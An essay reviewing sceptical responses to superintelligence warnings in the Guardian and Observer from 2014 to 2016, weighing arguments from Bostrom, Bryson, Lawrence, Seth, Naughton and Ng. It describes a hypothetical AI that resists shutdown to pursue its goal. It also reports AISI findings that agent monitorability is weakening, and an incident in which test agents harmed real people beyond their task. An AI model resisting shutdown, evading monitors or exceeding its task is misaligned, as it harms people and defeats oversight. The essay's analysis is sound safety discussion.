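# Skeptical voices on superintelligence risk in the Guardian and Observer, 2014–2016

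## What warnings were the sceptics answering?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across very many kinds of thinking. No such machine existed in 2014, but a philosopher's book, a businessman's remarks and a physicist's television interview brought the idea into the newspapers, along with the fear that one might end humanity. The Guardian, a British daily, and the Observer, its Sunday sister paper, carried these warnings between 2014 and 2016. They also gave space to people who thought the warnings were wrong or premature, or that other dangers from computers deserved more attention.

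The danger is usually called existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The AI of those years was narrow, which means that engineers built or trained each system for one kind of task, such as playing Go or transcribing speech. General intelligence is the ability to handle any intellectual task a person can. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, a September interview, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) granted that many narrow systems already beat people at their one task. He added that the few experimental systems with fully general learning ability were too slow to be of practical use. Anyone who feared superintelligence had to explain how machines would reach general intelligence and then exceed it.

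### Good's argument

For the last part of that journey the standard explanation dates from 1965. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in three steps:

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
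3. Those machines could design better ones still, and the process would repeat until it had left human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an intelligence explosion; later writers often call it the singularity. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and it was not meant as a warning. He mentioned control only in a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to manage it.

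Step two is close to true by definition. The third step is the contestable one, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Bostrom later expressed the issue as a fraction, which Miles Brundage explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book. The rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further), or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. At first human developers supply the effort. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the machine supplies most of it, so *O* rises with the machine's own intelligence, *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to *I*, growth is steady. If the difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows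 and there is no explosion, even though the machine keeps improving itself.

Nobody in 2014 knew which case was the real one. Among the doubters whom Brundage cites, the economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a label for many separate mental skills, so no single project could find one place to improve it and get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, made an informed guess that exponentially growing complexity might limit machines and brains alike. Hanson and Grace were disputing the speed of the process, but Bengio's limit, if it exists, would rule out superintelligence altogether.

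### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). It took up what Good had left as a proviso. Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable machine with badly chosen goals could destroy humanity without malice. His argument rests on two theses he had already defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012).

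According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". A machine could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom thought goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values.

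The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to stay in operation. It also has a reason to keep its goals from changing, since a later version with different goals would stop working on the present ones. Finally, it has a reason to seek better technology and more resources, which are useful for almost any goal.

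Bostrom's best-known example combines the two. A superintelligent agent has the sole goal of maximising the number of paperclips, and is powerful enough to get its way. It has a reason to eliminate people, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Bostrom said in the 2014 interview that such an agent would foresee an attempt to pull the plug and take precautions.

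Consciousness plays no part in either thesis. Bostrom objected to the word "drive", which the researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for the intermediate aims, because it suggests an urge like those people feel. He compared pursuing these aims to filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it. So a critic who argues against Bostrom that computers cannot feel anything would also have to show that good planning requires feeling.

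The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom noted that it implies nothing about how easily anyone could give a machine a particular goal. To argue from these theses that a catastrophe was likely, and not just possible, he also had to claim that a single machine could gain enough power to act on a global scale, and that builders would tend to specify its goals badly. For the second claim, Brundage repeats an illustration by Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people safe and happy seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The example shows how literal obedience can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence that competent engineers, testing as they went, would let it go that wrong.

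Bostrom was cautious about timing. He said in the interview that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive; the median answer in his survey of AI experts gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by mid-century. He also dismissed the *Terminator* films, because the danger he had in mind came from a machine's planning and had nothing in particular to do with robots. Brundage complained that many opinion articles nonetheless tried to debunk the warnings by listing what current AI could not do. Bostrom had conceded those limits, but he argued that keeping highly intelligent machines safe was a large enough challenge to justify serious research straight away, even if such machines were decades or more away.

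### The public warnings

Most newspaper readers met these ideas through famous people, in much shorter form. On 1 May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned of the danger in the Independent, another British newspaper. In June, Elon Musk, the head of the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told the broadcaster CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on AI because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". On 2 August, he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, he told an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that its developers were "summoning the demon".

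Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework. Musk is more tentative in the longer transcript in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He introduced the threat as a guess and said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some oversight, "maybe at the national and international level".

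Hawking returned to the subject on 2 December 2014, in a television interview with the BBC's Rory Cellan-Jones. Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, was using a new communication system that included a basic form of AI. Asked about that system, he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He gave the same reason as Good, that such a machine would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", while slow biological evolution held people back. The news site Rappler quoted him more fully. In that version, he first said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful, and he introduced the warning with "I think".

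Hawking's prediction was an old one. J. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, points out in his chapter *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that the roboticist Kevin Warwick had published something very similar in 1997. Hawking added his fame to it. His answer also left out Bostrom's whole discussion of goals, and Musk's demon was a metaphor, so a sceptic could reply fairly to either man without addressing the argument in Bostrom's book.

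The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with existential risk, then drafted an open letter for a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign, according to a notice dated 11 January from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The total later passed 8,000. The BBC headlined its story "Experts pledge to rein in AI research".

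The signatories had pledged nothing of the kind. The text of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a few paragraphs long, and the words "superintelligence" and "extinction" appear nowhere in it. The signatories praised AI's potential benefits, recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They asked for no ban and no slowdown. (The same institute did call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but that was in 2025.)

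A companion paper gave examples of the research they wanted. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) covered jobs and wages, legal liability for driverless cars, the control of autonomous weapons, and engineering problems. One of these problems involved a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again indefinitely. This is a household example of Bostrom's worry about badly chosen goals, and people can take it seriously without believing in superintelligence.

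The paper discussed superintelligence at the end of its long-term section. It quoted a 2008–09 panel of the field's main professional association, which had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still favoured more research. The paper argued only that a non-negligible probability was enough to justify a modest budget for research on the long-term questions, just as people insure their homes against fire without expecting one.

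The letter's modesty explains the range of people who signed it. They included Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, but also Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that one-sided coverage of the risks was giving the field a bad name. Signing the letter showed support for safety research but was poor evidence that the signatory expected a catastrophe.

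The last warning came from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported that a Reddit user asked him on 28 January 2015 how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned". He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and their intelligence to become a worry only "a few decades after that". He wrote that he agreed with Musk and could not understand why some people were unconcerned. Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research, had also signed the open letter, but The Week's *Bill Gates* noted that he had said only days before Gates's comments that he did not believe AI posed any great risk.

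### The two papers and their contributors

The Guardian began in Manchester in 1821 and the Observer in London in 1791. The Guardian's owners bought the Observer in 1993 and sold it in 2025, so from 2014 to 2016 the two papers shared an owner and a website, but each had its own staff and columnists.

Sceptics appeared in the Guardian and Observer as staff columnists, invited commentators or quoted researchers. A staff columnist writes regularly, usually chooses the subject and may return to it, so readers can follow how the view develops. An invited commentator is an outsider, often an academic, who argues a case at length in a single article. A quoted researcher has much less control, because a reporter chooses both the question and the sentence to print. None of the three speaks for the newspaper, which gives its own opinion in unsigned editorials.

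The following account of their arguments is incomplete. The Guardian's page for an August 2014 article by the roboticist Alan Winfield was inaccessible, and searches returned no pages from the paper's site. The evidence comes instead from the writers' own websites, university records and published studies, so some sceptics who appeared in the two papers are probably missing.

Those who do appear broadly either dismiss the existential warning or qualify it. Dismissing it means calling it mistaken or not worth attention now, while qualifying it means granting it some merit but calling it overstated, badly timed or aimed at the wrong danger. Bishop's chapter qualifies the warning, because he thinks Hawking is wrong about runaway machines but sees autonomous weapons as a real threat to humanity. The distinction is hardest to draw when the disagreement is about timing. Someone who calls superintelligence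 remote is dismissing the warning if they conclude that nobody need think about it yet, but qualifying it if they would still fund a little research.

A short quotation can hide which of the two a person means. In the BBC's report on Hawking, Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversational program Cleverbot, replied that he believed people would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". On its own that reads as a dismissal, but later in the report Carpenter says that nobody can know what a machine cleverer than people would do, and that it might conceivably destroy them.

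## Who were the sceptics, and what did they argue?

Five sceptics, all working in Britain, had some connection with the two papers. Joanna Bryson was an AI researcher at the University of Bath, Alan Winfield a roboticist in Bristol, Neil Lawrence a professor of machine learning at Sheffield, and Anil Seth a neuroscientist at Sussex. John Naughton wrote a regular column for the Observer. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argued that superintelligence was too distant to worry about, but none of the five relied mainly on that claim. Several argued at greater length outside the two papers.

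### Control

Bryson (2015) had little more than a hundred words in the Observer. Her university's record dates them to Monday 9 February 2015, but the Observer comes out on Sundays, so they may have appeared in print the day before.

She disliked hearing people say that AI "is going to take over". She argued that humanity keeps creating dangers as it gets smarter, citing climate change, species extinction and nuclear weapons. She thought it was wrong to see AI as alien, because it "just makes us smarter". To her, the important question was whether people could keep regulating themselves, AI included, well enough to avoid serious damage, and she thought they were doing "pretty well" so far. She argued that engineers could build safe systems and knew many ways to prevent mistakes, though nobody could guarantee that they would make none.

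Bryson qualified the warning but did not dismiss it, since she mentioned AI alongside nuclear weapons and admitted that there was no guarantee. But the story she objected to was a film plot in which machines rise against people. Bostrom's paperclip machine instead does what its builders asked, and thinking of it as an extension of human intelligence would not help them if they had asked for the wrong thing.

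Another reply to Bryson's appeal to the record so far is that engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures, so a good record shows that they can handle mistakes that people survive and correct. Bostrom feared a mistake that would leave nobody able to correct it. Bryson's own examples also fit her argument poorly, since by 2015 governments had known about climate change for decades and had not stopped it.

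The philosopher Nicholas Agar made a more careful case for optimism, though in an academic journal rather than in either newspaper. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) granted that AI presents problems that nobody can solve at present, but he distinguished unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they cannot. He was hopeful about AI. Whether that hope is rational depends partly on how well people control the systems they already have.

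The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, now has some evidence on that. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that "Alignment is not solved", meaning that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with growing autonomy, will always behave as intended. Developers therefore use monitors to block harmful actions. A monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and it can catch misbehaviour only if the agent leaves signs of it. The institute predicted in May 2026 that the foundations of this oversight would erode unless somebody intervened. Its tests since then indicate that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

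The finding counts against Bryson's confidence that people know "a lot of ways" to prevent mistakes, because one of the main ways is becoming less dependable as AI systems improve. It does not show that Bostrom was right, since these agents are not superintelligent.

An incident at the same institute gives Bryson's view more support. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which staff gave agents internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By 1 October 2026 it was able to resume most of its work. People noticed a failure, stopped and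 made repairs, much as Bryson said they could, although one of those repairs was more monitoring.

Bryson later still held that AI extends human powers, but this led her to a different worry. In a statement on her blog, Bryson (2018) argued that AI gives individuals new ways to act and perceive, "for better and for worse", and that it also makes people more exchangeable, which she expected to increase inequality. Her emphasis had changed, but the statement gives no sign that she had come to fear a takeover.

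Winfield was more dismissive. In August 2014 the Guardian published an article in which he rejected the fear of superintelligence. He gave his reasons in a 2017 speech at a British Academy debate. The website Robohub published the speech as *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017). Winfield answered no, and called an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy" that was perhaps interesting to discuss in the pub.

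Winfield said AI needed "rather dull" safety engineering of the kind used in washing machines, cars and aeroplanes. In his account, people first agree on ethical principles, standards bodies turn those principles into ways of assessing and reducing risks, and regulators then give the standards force. The British Standards Institution had taken the second step for robots in April 2016 with a standard called BS 8611. Passengers trust aeroplanes because the industry is highly regulated and because investigators openly examine accidents, and Winfield wanted a similar body to investigate crashes of driverless cars. He was also leading work on a transparency standard, which would require that people can always find out why a machine made a particular decision.

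This is a sensible programme for the machines of 2017, but Winfield gave no argument for the word "fantasy". Air safety has improved through the study of crashes, but that method has the same limit as Bryson's appeal to the record, because it works only if someone survives to investigate. Winfield's transparency principle is more relevant to Bostrom's concern, since an overseer who could always see why a machine was acting might detect a bad plan in time. Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that such transparency is getting harder to achieve.

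Winfield also had a grievance about the press. In 2009 a journalist rang him about a meeting on robot ethics, and the two agreed that it was a dull story about scientists behaving responsibly. The headline that Sunday was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots". Winfield spent the next few days denying this on the radio, which may help explain why he had little patience with the warnings of 2014.

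### Nearer harms

Winfield ended his speech by asking whether the "rather unintelligent" systems that already decided loan applications respected people's rights and privacy. Lawrence had raised a similar concern two years earlier in *How to Prevent Creeping Artificial Intelligence Becoming Creepy*, published in the Guardian's Media & Tech Network on 12 June 2015.

Lawrence began with two pictures of AI. One was the loyal companion, like the computer in *Star Trek*. The other, which he attributed to Musk, was a machine that becomes self-aware and turns its knowledge against people. He thought real computers resembled neither, because they had plenty of knowledge and computing power but very little emotional intelligence, and understood people far less well than a dog understands its owner.

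Meanwhile another kind of AI, which Lawrence called "creeping" AI, was arriving almost unnoticed. Facebook ranked posts, Google placed advertisements and Amazon recommended purchases by using people's past behaviour to predict what they would do next. He said this became "creepy" when the computer second-guessed people who did not know where its knowledge came from or what its motivations were. He wanted people to understand the systems better as the systems came to understand them. For the moment, he wrote, the computer was "closer to a hammer than a horse", though it could still do harm if mishandled.

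Lawrence's article qualifies the warning by pointing to a different danger. It never mentions Bostrom, and it sets aside only the fear of self-aware machines like those in films. Other critics had done the same. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (January 2015), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studied long-term AI risk, complained that the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle had both matched Bostrom to the nearest "evil robot panic" stereotype and stopped there.

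Lawrence was right about the nearer harm, but that harm does not show how large the later one is. The two may also be connected. If a simple system can predict people's behaviour from their data, a more capable system with a badly chosen goal could use the same ability to achieve that goal. The argument for attending to the nearer harm first also depends on the premise that attention to one takes attention from the other, which Lawrence added the following year.

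### Lawrence against Bostrom's book

In 2016 Lawrence criticised *Superintelligence* at length on his own website. This critique did not appear in the Guardian, but it answers Bostrom's actual argument in a way that none of the five did in the paper.

Lawrence began with an analogy to machine tools. Engineers long ago built tools that could make more precise tools, which made still more precise ones, until the results far exceeded anything a person could produce by hand. This runaway process, of the kind Good described, ended when it met physical limits. Lawrence expected intelligence to meet limits too, because intelligent decisions depend on prediction and errors in prediction accumulate. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, halving the initial error adds only one day of useful forecasting, however much work the improvement took. In Bostrom's fraction, recalcitrance eventually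 grows faster than effort, and growth levels off.

This argument is weaker if the ceiling on intelligence is far above the human level. Bostrom thought it was, and Lawrence wrote that he tended to agree, adding only that the results would be less unimaginable than Bostrom made out. That concedes most of what Bostrom needs. People face the same uncertainty about the future as machines do, and a machine can out-plan them without seeing very far ahead.

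A second argument concerned the difference between human and machine intelligence. Lawrence compared how fast a mind computes with how fast it can communicate:

- A computer that performs 10 billion operations a second, with a connection of 1 billion bits a second, has a ratio of about 10.
- A brain that performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and communicates at about 100 bits a second, has a ratio of about 10¹³.

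Lawrence admitted that estimates for the brain are uncertain, but even a large error would leave an enormous gap. People think far more than they can say, and he suspected that they became intelligent partly because they had to model one another's unspoken thoughts. If emotional intelligence comes from this limit on communication, a machine without the limit might never acquire it. Improving one mental ability might also make another worse, as making a car lighter can make it weaker. A machine that beat people at everything might therefore be impossible.

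A machine could be dangerous without surpassing humans at everything. By Bostrom's definition, a machine that was poor at sympathy could still be a superintelligence, and it would be dangerous if it excelled at strategy, engineering and persuasion.

Lawrence's most interesting objection was to the goal Bostrom gave his imagined machine. Bostrom described an AI told to make a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted them correctly, so it keeps using up resources to reduce a tiny remaining doubt. Lawrence thought this was stupid, because the intelligent response to uncertainty is often to wait, and he noted that the mathematics of control under uncertainty supports this. He called the machine a "savant idiot", supposedly better than people in every way but unable to see that its project was absurd. He argued that even the simplest person balances several conflicting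 goals, so a machine with one crude goal would fall short of human intelligence.

There are two replies to Lawrence's argument. The first is that waiting is wise when acting means losing something of value or when more information is on the way. Lawrence wrote that the right moment to act depends on what would be lost by acting and by making a mistake, but a machine that cares only about paperclips puts no value on the resources it uses up, so caution gives it no reason to stop. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that skill at planning does not determine the planner's goals. Lawrence counted good sense about goals as part of intelligence, as people often do, but defining the word that way does not make a skilled planner any safer.

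Bensinger's only recorded objection to Lawrence concerned the definition of intelligence. Lawrence had defined it as using information to take decisions that save energy. Bensinger and another reader, Michael Tetelman, pointed out that this was loosely put, and Lawrence agreed and added the words "in pursuit of a given task". This brought him closer to Bostrom, because if intelligence is efficiency at a given task, a machine that makes paperclips very efficiently is intelligent, however foolish the task.

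Readers also referred Lawrence to an exchange between Bensinger and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who had reviewed the same book. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Bensinger argued that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made, such as that intelligence could be infinite or that a generally intelligent machine would be easy to build. Part of this criticism applies to Lawrence, who read Bostrom as requiring a machine that surpasses people in every respect. It does not answer Lawrence's point about prediction, which would also hold for a finite intelligence.

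Lawrence also had objections that did not depend on the nature of intelligence. Bostrom took seriously the idea of copying a whole brain into a computer but dismissed devices that connect brains to computers, although researchers would probably need such devices to learn what to copy. Bostrom also wrote as if governments could speed up or slow down chosen lines of research, whereas Lawrence compared research to sailing into unmapped waters. Finally, Bostrom left out data, which had driven the recent advances. Much of that data was personal, so Lawrence argued that better rules on personal data could influence AI straight away.

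Lawrence dismissed Bostrom's concerns as "implausible" over such long periods and feared that images of Armageddon would distract people from urgent problems. He gave no evidence that they would. The research agenda that accompanied the open letter of January 2015 covered both near and distant problems, which suggests that researchers, at least, could attend to both. The disagreement stayed civil. Lawrence called Bostrom's attempt to look so far ahead admirable, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford later invited Lawrence to give a seminar on his criticisms.

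### Bodies and consciousness

Seth's article responded to Hawking. The Guardian published it on 3 December 2014, the day after the BBC interview, under the headline *Why we must not stall technological progress, despite its threat to humanity*. Seth posted an amended version on his own site, titled *Should we fear the technological singularity?*, and its wording may differ from what the paper printed.

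Of the five, he took the warning most seriously at the time. He thought a runaway process in AI might be highly unlikely, but its effects would be so large that people should try to estimate the likelihood, reduce it and plan for the possibility. He also distinguished how severe a risk is from how near it is, two things Bensinger accused other critics of confusing.

Seth objected that talk of intelligence leaves out consciousness and the fact that people have bodies that must keep themselves going ("self-sustaining flesh bags"). AI research dealt little with either, and he thought it "far from clear" that a truly autonomous, self-driven machine was possible without them. He did not explain why. One possible reason is that a living thing must act to stay alive, so it has aims of its own, while a computer has nothing at stake.

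That would be a good reason to doubt the story Seth himself told, in which artificial minds start "developing their own goals" and escape human control. He illustrated it with *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and mentioned Bostrom only briefly, alongside Musk. In Bostrom's argument, people supply the goal, and the machine needs no feelings to pursue it. The confusion was common enough that Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, grouped his answers to several critics, including Searle, under "consciousness confusion" in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015).

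Seth's point was more modest than Searle's, and part of it stands, because nobody has shown that a machine without a body can be autonomous in the full sense he meant. But the agents that Taylor and colleagues study have enough autonomy to cause harm. They carry out long tasks, and sometimes do things that nobody intended, without a body or any demonstrated consciousness.

He made two other points that do not depend on this dispute. The first was that if AI became conscious, people would have ethical responsibilities towards it, whatever it did to them. The second was that long before any singularity, AI could let people do harm at a greater distance. He wrote that military drones had already reduced a life-and-death decision to the click of a button, and that better AI would make even the click unnecessary.

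### Tools that extend people

Naughton hardly counts as a sceptic about superintelligence, although he was sceptical about the computers he used. He made his fullest statement on the website Edge, rather than in the Observer, after Edge asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. Naughton (2015), in *When I Say "Bruno Latour" I Don't Mean "Banana Till"*, described himself as a follower of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who wanted computers to augment the human intellect, which Naughton called "power steering for the mind".

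The title of Naughton's article comes from his dictation software, which had misheard the name of a French philosopher. Naughton wanted to ask his computer whether Robert Nozick's theory of how the state evolves is really an extreme case of network effects, and to get an answer about as good as an average graduate student's. The technology had always been too crude for this, and he thought it was "still a long way off".

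Lawrence had a similar hope. He expected people and computers to develop together, so that any contest would be between computers and "augmented" humans. Bryson similarly remarked that AI makes people smarter. But augmentation is a weak argument against Bostrom, because it describes what people want from computers rather than what computers will become, and because a partnership between person and machine lasts only as long as the person has something to add.

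Naughton saw the difficulty himself. He wanted an assistant that could "think for itself", and such a machine is no longer much like power steering. He ended the essay with Bostrom's image of a train that reaches "Humanville Station", the point of human-level intelligence, and rushes through without slowing down. "He's right," Naughton wrote, and told himself to be careful what he wished for. So the essay at most qualifies Bostrom's view, and Naughton ends by agreeing with him.

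The assistant arrived sooner than the essay suggested. In an Observer column from about the start of 2025, which he excerpted on his blog, Naughton described AI agents as a digital secretary, "Miss Moneypenny on steroids". A person gives the agent a goal, "possibly even vague", and the agent breaks it into steps and carries them out. His examples were travel plans and overflowing inboxes, and the excerpt does not mention Bostrom. But Bostrom had worried about a machine that makes its own plan to meet a vaguely stated goal, and Naughton's example is much closer to that than dictation software was.

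## Is it like worrying about overpopulation on Mars?

Naughton's "still a long way off" was a passing remark, but Andrew Ng based his whole reply to the warnings on how far off dangerous AI was. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. He compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the comparison changed as he repeated it.

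The fullest version of the comparison is in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview on the website Fusion. Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and then die there of pollution, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on something so remote.

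Ng's undated Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, refers to worry about "evil superintelligence" and adds, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reports the third version, from a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." None of these pages mentions the Guardian or the Observer, so it is unclear which article in either paper carried the remark.

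A weapon that picks its own victims needs no general intelligence, so killer robots of that kind could arrive long before superintelligence. "Evil" suggests malice, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 forum thread whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", also noticed that Ng blurred these distinctions. The commenter wrote that Ng had rejected the Hollywood story and the idea that the danger was near, but that it was unclear what he thought of the orthogonality thesis.

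Ng's claim also became broader. In the interview he was explaining his own choice of work, but on Quora he wrote that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". A researcher can have good reasons not to work on a problem even if it is reasonable for others to do so.

As a general argument, the comparison needs three premises:

1. The danger is very distant.
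2. Nobody can do anything useful about it yet.
3. Time and money spent on it would do more good elsewhere.

All of them are true of overpopulation on Mars.

### How far away did it look?

Ng had technical reasons for thinking human-level AI was far off. He told Fusion that it would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". Translation programs had processed far more Chinese and English than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. On Quora he added that nearly all the value of deep learning, the method behind the recent advances, still came from examples that people had labelled, which were scarce.

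This was a fair description of AI at the time, but it does not support an estimate of hundreds of years. When the Fusion interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng talked about algorithms, and the interviewer remarked that he had not answered. On Quora he wrote that researchers hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one". If so, nobody could be confident that it was centuries away. He also named learning from unlabelled data as a promising direction, and large language models later learned mostly that way.

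Newspapers and websites often contrasted Ng with Hawking, Musk and Gates because he built AI. In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander complained that such articles kept quoting the same few researchers, and he responded with a list of his own on Slate Star Codex. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* named ten living researchers, as well as Good and the computing pioneer Alan Turing. To be included, researchers had to be prominent in universities or industry and to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk or both. The list included Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who expected a boom in AI around 2020 and human-level machines by the mid-2020s.

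The list disproved the claim that no serious researcher was concerned. It did not show how many were, because Alexander had picked the names and some of the people he picked were not afraid. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed it.

Etzioni tried to measure opinion across the field with an anonymous survey, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's main professional association, sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for long and significant contributions to AI. The only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

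| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two rows into a figure of 92% and wrote in MIT Technology Review that these fellows thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a phrase of his own. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeated the figure and summed up the experts' view as "Not much". A fellow who expected superintelligence in 26 years would have given the same answer as the one who commented "Centuries most likely", so the survey offers little support for Ng's timescale.

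In a reply published by the magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had missed Bostrom's point, because Bostrom had written that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book". Etzioni had counted Russell himself among the 92% because Russell had answered "more than 25 years". The survey also had no question about danger. When Bostrom asked the most-cited AI researchers about it, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes outcomes that are bad on balance but well short of catastrophe.

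Dafoe and Russell also recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a good warning against being confident that a technology is far off, though AI enthusiasts have also expected too much too soon in the past. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but still thought that claims about risk should rest on data.

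### When is it reasonable to wait?

Alexander thought the two camps disagreed less about when human-level AI would arrive than about when to start preparing. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) supports him. Its writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but still wanted research to begin because they thought preparation would probably take several decades.

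Suppose, purely for illustration, that preparation takes 40 years. If the danger is 300 years away, people can wait 260 years before they start. If it is 50 years away they can wait ten, and if it is 30 years away they are already ten years late. Since nobody knows the date, a more realistic example spreads the chances over several dates:

| Chance | Danger arrives in | Time to prepare, starting now | Time to prepare, starting in 25 years |
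|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 30 years | 5 years |
| 30% | 60 years | 60 years | 35 years |
| 60% | 300 years | 300 years | 275 years |

In this example, the chance that people will not be ready is 10% if they start now and 40% if they wait 25 years. Waiting quadruples the risk even though the danger is most likely centuries away, as Ng supposed.

Waiting looks better if it speeds up the work, since later researchers could experiment on real systems instead of guessing at their design. If the delay cut the work from 40 years to 30, 35 years would be enough in the middle row, and the chance of being late would fall back to 10%. David McAllester, one of the researchers on Alexander's list, expected something like this. He thought the first generally intelligent machines would be safe and make an excellent test bed for control methods, although he considered what might come after them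 extremely dangerous.

This is the best support for Ng's second premise, but it requires the safe period to last long enough for researchers to use it. Alexander thought that much of the disagreement depended on this point, because in a "hard takeoff" machines would improve too fast for anyone to respond. The Mars comparison is misleading here because settlers would watch their numbers rise for generations before the planet became crowded.

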